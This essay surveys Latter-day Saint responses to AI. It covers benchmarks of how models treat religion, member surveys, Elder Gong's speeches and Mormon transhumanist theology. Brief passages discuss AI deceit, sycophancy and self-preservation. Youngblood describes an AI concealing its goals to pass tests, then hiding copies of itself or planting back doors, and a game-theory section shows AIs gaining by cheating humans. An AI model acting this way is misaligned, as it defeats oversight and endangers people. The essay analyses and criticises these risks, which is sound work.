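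The full set of questions provides better evidence. Models were not much more likely to mention religion when people expected it, with a correlation of only 0.257 between people's expectations and models' behavior. Wingate and colleagues add that models mention religion more readily for abstract questions than for practical troubles such as grief, but elsewhere they list grief among the topics with higher scores. They acknowledge that the benchmark does not measure the quality of the religious content. *FaithfulBench* (2026) addresses the related question of whether a model's advice upholds the faith that the user professes.

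The second part concerns conversion. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models with messages from a simulated user who had belonged to one religion for life and now felt drawn to another. There were 182 possible moves among the 14 religions, counting atheism and agnosticism. GPT-5.4 rated each reply from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging), and its ratings agreed closely with those of six people on a sample of 28 replies. On average, models encouraged people to join the Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh faiths more than to leave them. They did the reverse for Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. Religion News Service reported that the consortium described Latter-day Saints as "somewhat disfavored".

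Israelsen and colleagues do not assume that these differences are bias, since religions differ in what they demand and in whether they welcome converts. In BYU Magazine's *Schooling AI on Faith* (2026), Wingate goes further and says that "neutrality ought to be the standard". However, in one of the replies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jewish user drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses that former members report serious psychological harm from leaving. If the warning is accurate, a strictly neutral model would have to withhold information the user needs.

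In the third part, models took a multiple-choice test on dozens of religions, and newer and larger models generally did better. The B. H. Roberts Foundation helped pay for the first study, and Coates co-wrote both papers. The maker of a chatbot designed to be favorable to the Church therefore helped judge how other chatbots treat religion.

### What members think is appropriate

Matthew Miles, a political scientist at BYU-Idaho, Peter Cardon, who teaches business communication at the University of Southern California, and a third author studied whether members were following their leaders' guidance on AI. The Salt Lake Tribune's *LDS leaders have warned against treating A.I. like God. Are members listening?* (2026) reports their results from 1,797 self-identified members in the United States. The polling firm Centiment ran surveys in fall 2025 and fall 2026. In 2025, BYU-Idaho students added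 a snowball sample, in which participants recruit other participants.

The researchers sorted members into three groups. Silicon Saints use AI throughout their religious lives, Compartmentalizers use it often but mostly keep it out of their faith, and Spiritual Skeptics avoid it. The last column of the table comes from the 2025 results that Miles and Cardon presented at the conference where Gong spoke.

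| Group | Share of members | "Very active" in the Church | Approve of an AI coach for spiritual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Saints | about a third | nearly 60% | 69% |
| Compartmentalizers | about 45% | 49% | 30% |
| Spiritual Skeptics | about a quarter | 40% | 19% |

Between 2025 and 2026, the share of members who thought it appropriate to get AI advice on personal ethical dilemmas rose from about a quarter to 42 percent. The share willing to discuss their personal worthiness with a chatbot rose from 17 to 29 percent. Worthiness means living by the Church's standards, and members normally discuss it with a local leader in a private interview, for instance before they enter a temple. Over the same year, concern about inaccurate information from AI fell by 13 percentage points.

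Miles and Cardon think that leaders are struggling to influence members' behavior, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Should you confess your sins to A.I.?* (2026). Approval of AI as a moral adviser rose between the two survey waves, even though the Church published its *Handbook* section in that period. But approval of using AI to write a church talk, the use that leaders had criticized most plainly, stayed close to its 2025 level of 64 percent. The guidance may have kept it from rising as approval of other uses did. The survey cannot show whether this happened because it had no comparison group that never received the guidance. It is also better evidence of what members consider acceptable than of what they do.

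In these data, very active members are more likely than others to be Silicon Saints, but most very active members belong to the two more cautious groups. Given the sizes of the groups, the percentages in the table imply that about 38 percent of very active members are Silicon Saints, compared with about 26 percent of everyone else. The difference may arise because active members have more talks to write and lessons to teach, which gives them more occasions to use AI for religious purposes. It does not necessarily mean that they care less about what the apostles say.

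The sample may also not represent members generally. People who join a commercial survey panel may be more comfortable with technology than other members, and students who recruit through people they know will tend to find people like themselves. If the 2025 figures include the snowball sample, some of the change by 2026 could reflect differences in who answered. The three groups also simplify the data, since statistical methods can find types where there are no sharp divisions. Times and Seasons' *Manufacturing Mormon Types from Noise* makes that criticism of a different typology of Latter-day Saints.

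Other American Christians show a similar but weaker pattern. The research firm Barna polled 1,514 US adults in November 2025, using quotas for age, region, education and other characteristics (*AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians*). Christianity Daily reports that 34 percent of practicing Christians agreed, at least somewhat, that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's. Among all respondents, the figure was 30 percent.

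## Is AI a tool or a child? Where the association and the Church part

Members can take moral advice from a chatbot without believing it is more than a machine. Gong tells them it is only a machine. Cannon thinks AI may become more than that, and he bases part of his case on Gong's words.

### Gong's position

In *Faith, Ethics, and Human Dignity in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Gong (2025) told religious leaders meeting in Istanbul that AI "is not and cannot be God", because it learns from data that people supply and its moral principles are "only those its creators consciously inject and align". He argued that superhuman reasoning would not change this, since reasoning alone does not define a human being, let alone God. He said that "man can create AI, but AI cannot create God", and compared attempts to deify AI to the Tower of Babel.

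The word "consciously" is hard to defend. In *Faith, Moral Compass, and the Gift of Possibility*, his speech in Athens the following May, Gong (2026) listed deceit, sycophancy and self-preservation among AI's tendencies and added that nobody really knows how these systems work inside. Presumably no developer put those tendencies there on purpose. By September, Gong (2026) was writing in *AI is not value–neutral* that every AI system reflects choices about which sources to trust and what to do when human values conflict. He pointed out that even making a model neutral requires someone to decide what neutrality means, which is a problem for Wingate's proposal to make neutrality the standard. Gong could drop "consciously" and still hold that a model's values all come from people, whether or not anyone intended them.

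In Athens, Gong also said that AI "personas" need a stable character, and reasons as well as rules. People do not usually give reasons to a tool, but a developer who does not think a model is a person might train it on reasons because it then behaves better in situations the rules do not cover. Gong still called AI a tool in that speech, and said that people, "and not any technology", must take responsibility for the future.

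Gong's views on AI carry more weight than those of most Church leaders. He co-chairs the committee that oversees the Church's AI working group, according to Deseret News. Still, he noted in the Istanbul text that he was personally responsible for his remarks. The closest thing to an institutional statement on AI's moral status is his announcement that the Church will avoid wording that suggests AI has moral agency or spiritual capacity. That policy is about language, and the Church does not seem to have an official teaching on whether an AI could have a spirit.

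The Church does not seem to have an official position on transhumanism either. Its silence might reflect disapproval, or only that no leader has yet needed to answer. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Lincoln Cannon Essays* records Cannon's 2023 argument that Mormon transhumanism is compatible with faithful membership, and nothing official contradicts him. Youngblood, the association's president, took his invitation to speak at a conference in the Church Office Building in November 2025 as a sign of "growing recognition". However, independent organizers put on the conference, so the invitation is weak evidence of what Church leaders think of the association.

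### Cannon's reading of the Istanbul speech

Cannon (2025), in *God, Humanity, and Artificial Intelligence*, called Gong's speech perhaps the most important that any Church leader had given on AI. He found in it a pattern of creation passed down: "Humanity is to AI as God is to humanity". On this analogy, AIs are humanity's spirit children. They rank below humanity, and people owe them the kind of guidance that God gives people. Cannon agrees with Gong that AI is not God, but adds that AI "should become God with us", as humans should become God with those who came before them.

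Gong did not say this. Cannon infers it from two passages in the speech, one asking that no small group of technologists dictate AI's moral compass and another warning against concentrated power. Cannon reasons that an AI free of such control would have a moral compass of its own, increasingly like human moral agency. That doesn't follow. When a large, divided assembly writes a national constitution, no single faction controls the text, but people still decide what goes into it. Gong asked for more people to have a say in AI's values, which is compatible with AI having no say in them.

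Cannon also thinks "tool" is generally a poor word for anything capable of a moral compass, now or later. He points out that scripture calls people "instruments in the hands of God" without meaning that God exploits them. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks that calling AI a tool rules out its being a partner, but it doesn't show that AI can be one.

Cannon had made a bolder guess about Gong the year before. When Gong introduced the Church's AI principles in March 2024, he spoke of taking "our soul", which Latter-day Saints understand as a body and a spirit, and bringing the two together "in new ways" that could bless God's children. In *The Church on Artificial Intelligence*, Cannon wrote, "I think he was hinting at spiritual procreation", meaning that people who develop AI are repeating God's work of creating them. Gong's sentence is obscure, but both the soul and the children in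 it are human. Gong's later statements make the guess even less likely. Two weeks after Cannon's essay on the Istanbul speech, Gong told the November conference that AI cannot enter into covenants, the binding promises between God and his children.

### A second council in heaven

*The Second War in Heaven* (Cannon, 2024), a talk at the association's 2024 conference, describes how humans should raise these children. It tells the story of the council in heaven twice. In the first version, the Gods test their spirit children and give bodies to those who prove trustworthy. They withhold bodies from Lucifer and his followers, who want one spirit raised above the rest.

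In the second version, humans have built the internet, connected it to sensors and factories, and made AI in their own image. Some AIs propose that humanity test them and upgrade only those that prove aligned with human goals. A rival AI promises to upgrade everyone and asks in return, "give me your power". Cannon rejects the offer because a singleton would need nobody's cooperation and could serve the narrow interests of a company, a government or a church, or turn against human values. He applies the same standard to heaven, writing elsewhere that only "decentralized Godhood" deserves worship.

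Cannon calls his policy the decentralized acceleration of intelligence. He means that people and AIs should both become more intelligent, with no single agent in control, and that those who would dominate others should not get more power. He therefore opposes both indiscriminate acceleration and indiscriminate deceleration. He also warns that a second war might begin over slavery, as he thinks the first did.

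An AI could pass the tests without being trustworthy. In *Algorithmic Advent*, Youngblood illustrates the problem with his dog, which stays off the couch while the family is home but leaves evidence of having been there while they were out. Training taught the dog what the family dislikes without changing what it wants. He thinks an AI might similarly learn to conceal its goals, then use the responsibilities it is given to hide copies of itself or plant back doors in infrastructure. Testing before each upgrade would catch only the AIs that deceive badly, and the more skilled ones would be upgraded. Gradual upgrades would still limit the damage from any one mistake, provided that humans could reverse them.

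The scheme is also in some tension with the warning about slavery. Cannon's AIs gain power by proving that they share human goals, which is a reasonable precaution with a machine but a harsh way to raise a child. Latter-day Saints believe that people on earth fail constantly and can repent, but the talk describes no way for an AI to repent if it fails its test.

### Would superintelligences cooperate with people?

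Cannon expects this policy to be safe because "decentralized superintelligence would almost certainly cooperate, ensuring alignment". He doesn't argue for this claim in the talk. In his essay on decentralization, he reasons that an intelligence that needs others' help has to take account of them, but how well this supports his claim depends heavily on whose help it needs.

A simple repeated game, with invented numbers, shows why. Two equally strong AIs each gain 3 a year by cooperating. If one cheats, it gains 5 in the first year, but the other retaliates and each then gets only 1 a year. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be how much an AI values next year's gains relative to this year's. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − *d*), and cheating is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperating is worth more whenever *d* is above one half, so two reasonably patient AIs will keep cooperating.

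If humans take the place of one AI, they are too weak to retaliate effectively, so the AI that cheats them still gets 4 a year afterward. Cheating is now worth 5 + 4*d*/(1 − *d*), which is more than the 3/(1 − *d*) from cooperating, however patient the AI is. The claim that decentralized superintelligences cooperate would still be true if the AIs cooperated almost perfectly with one another while people lost everything.

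Other AIs might protect people. Small countries have often survived because none of their large neighbors would let another take them. But in the eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves. People would be safer if some powerful AIs cared about them for their own sake. Their safety would then depend on those AIs' values, though, and someone would have to solve the alignment problem (giving AI goals compatible with human ones) before decentralization could help.

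Competition can also make that problem harder to solve. Evan Hadfield, who spoke at the same 2024 conference as Cannon, describes in *Collective Intelligence vs. Artificial Intelligence* (2024) a race to the bottom in which rival organizations cut corners to develop AI first. Having many developers is a kind of decentralization, and here it increases the danger. Cannon could reply that companies are centralized internally, so a world of competing companies is fragmented rather than decentralized. But if he counts power as decentralized only where the parties already need each other's cooperation, his claim becomes true almost by definition and no longer predicts what a world with many superintelligences would be like.

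Cannon's more recent writing suggests a better answer: humans should not remain the weaker party. In *The Urgency of Superintelligent Communion*, Cannon (2026) calls for integrating human and machine intelligence as far as compassionate cooperation allows. He argues that communities achieve theosis together and warns that the chance to shape superhuman intelligence is passing. The economist Glen Weyl makes a related argument without the theology. He told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that digital systems become dangerous when people separate them from human participation, because they lose the feedback that keeps them stable. Weyl is talking about how engineers and institutions use AI, which is much easier to arrange than integrating human and machine intelligence.

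### Youngblood and Hadfield

Youngblood shares Cannon's hope that AIs may be "a form of spiritual offspring", but he dwells longer on what could go wrong. He calls misaligned AI an existential risk and considers a sudden loss of human control a failure, though some transhumanists look forward to it. He is optimistic because of the New God Argument, reasoning that if other civilizations have become superhuman, they got past this danger and humans can too. This is not much help, however, because the argument doesn't explain how they did it.

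Hadfield is the most pessimistic of the three and thinks the catastrophe has already begun. He defines AI as any system that makes decisions autonomously, learns, processes large amounts of data, pursues goals and affects the world. He says corporations fit this definition, so AI has existed since 1844, when Britain passed the Joint Stock Companies Act about 150 days after Joseph Smith's King Follett sermon. He argues that corporations pursue profit at the expense of human welfare, and he blames them for climate change and mass extinction. He imagines that Exxon secretly built a superintelligent adviser in the 1970s and asks whether the world would look very different today.

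Some of his evidence is wrong. Parliament introduced general limited liability in 1855, not 1844, and few climate scientists would agree that past emissions have already locked in four degrees of warming. His definition also requires decisions "without human intervention", but a corporation acts through employees who can refuse, resign or talk to the press. A company staffed by AI would lack that restraint, so digital AI poses a danger that existing corporations don't.

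Hadfield's remedy is democratic control, and he finds support for it in the King Follett sermon's account of God giving laws to lesser intelligences. Cannon and Youngblood cast humanity as God in this story and AI as the lesser intelligences, whereas Hadfield wants people to make laws over new technologies so that people can advance. Members of the association can therefore share a sermon, a fear of concentrated power and a conference program without agreeing that AI is humanity's child. They do seem to agree that it would be dangerous for a single power to control the world. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *artificial intelligence* page lists an article arguing that centralized power would remain a high risk even under an empathetic superintelligence.

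### Whether a made thing can have a spirit

Gong's theological objection to treating AI as a child rests on where intelligence comes from. As Deseret News (2025) reports, he told the November conference that "divine and human intelligence are not and cannot be artificial", using "intelligence" in the scriptural sense of light and truth. Richardson, in *Elder Gerrit W. Gong*, summarizes Gong's view that this intelligence is eternal, is inseparable from the soul and rises with it in the resurrection. Doctrine and Covenants 93:29 supports Gong, saying that intelligence "was not created or made, neither indeed can be".

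Youngblood accepts the verse but denies that it excludes AI. Parents do not make their child's intelligence from nothing either. They provide a body in which it can appear, and he thinks an intelligence could also appear in a computer with the right software and training. This answers the claim that a manufactured object cannot have an intelligence, but the verse gives no way to tell whether any particular computer has one.

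How well the reply works depends on what an intelligence was before God organized it. If it was raw material, as in the older view, engineers might organize some of it into a new individual, much as God did. If every intelligence has always been an individual, engineers could only build a machine for an existing one to live in. This is harder to believe because models can be copied. A company can run a thousand copies of a model in the morning and delete them by evening, and it would be strange if a thousand eternal individuals came and went with them.

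Youngblood's comparison with procreation also fits Cannon's term badly. In ordinary Latter-day Saint belief, human parents supply the body and God fathers the spirit. Members have generally expected to have spirit children of their own only after exaltation. If building AI resembles having a baby, any spirit in the machine would be God's child and humanity's younger sibling.

Cannon argues more carefully about moral agency, which he says comes in degrees. He cites the Book of Moses, in which God gives humans their agency in Eden, and Doctrine and Covenants 93, which describes spirits as innocent in the beginning and Jesus as growing "from grace to grace". In his view, an AI might likewise learn good and evil with human help. These passages do suggest that agency can grow, but they describe beings that Latter-day Saints already regard as intelligences, so they cannot show that a machine can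 have any agency. They are also consistent with Bednar's view that AI is a set of equations.

Even if AI had a spirit, that would not make it a candidate for godhood. Doctrine and Covenants 77 says that animals have spirits, but Latter-day Saints do not expect them to become gods.

### Bodies and covenants

Both men believe that godhood involves a body. Gong includes embodied experience among the gifts that define human beings, and in Athens he quoted the scripture that "the spirit and the body are the soul of man". Cannon's mandate argument depends on a glorified body. In 2024 he said that AI was not yet embodied as humans are, which fits the Latter-day Saint order of creation, where spirits come first and bodies later. But in the essay on Gong's speech, he refers to technology as AI's body. If a data center counts as a body, AI already has what the Gods in his story gave only to spirits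 who had proved themselves. If it doesn't, a robot might be the next step, but a robot wears out, and Cannon has not explained how it would become glorified.

Gong and Cannon disagree most deeply over how anyone becomes like God. For Gong, exaltation depends on a covenant relationship, and "in no fundamental way can AI enter into covenantal relationships". In a June 2026 Church video described by Deseret News (2026), he said AI "can answer questions, but it cannot answer prayers". Cannon replies, in effect, that grace can work through engineering. He writes that if AI helps people grow and learn, they should count it among the means of their eventual exaltation.

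The Church's practice is close to Cannon's view that AI can be a means to exaltation. It already uses AI to find ancestors who need ordinances, which makes AI a means to exaltation in the same way a good index is. Cannon goes further when he compares an AI choosing to align with human flourishing to a person choosing reconciliation with God. That reconciliation depends on the Atonement, and humans, as AI's creators, would be sinners themselves with no atonement to offer.

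### AI succeeding humanity

If Gong is right, AI is equipment and could not succeed humanity in any sense that matters to God, even if it kept running after the last person died. People would have no duty to make room for AI, and keeping control of it would wrong nobody. The danger is that this view might be mistaken about what AI is. A contributor to a theologians' debate on the tedp Substack warns that concern for the human can become a pride that denies moral significance to any other form of person. The writer adds that posthuman beings would not have to make humans obsolete.

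Cannon agrees with that last point. In Latter-day Saint belief, a child who becomes like God does not replace the Father, and Cannon wants humans and AI to rise together in the same way. An AI that exterminated its makers would repeat Lucifer's rebellion. If people enslaved AI, they would share the blame for what followed.

But Cannon's formal argument does not guarantee this hope for AI. A civilization of machines that had outlived its makers could meet his definition of a superhuman civilization. To rule this out, he would have to add that the ancestors survive and share in what their descendants become.

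Youngblood argues that survival alone is not enough. He writes that humans whom AI treated as "pets or prey" would have stopped progressing, which for a Latter-day Saint is damnation. He believes the only way to avoid this is to "gradually merge with our machines", which he compares to wearing glasses or having a pacemaker fitted. He wants this merging to perfect humanity in Christ, not to leave it behind. But a person can refuse a pacemaker without losing standing among those who accept one. If merging with AI were the only way to keep progressing, anyone who declined would face the damnation he describes. It is hard to see how such a choice would respect the moral agency he wants to protect.
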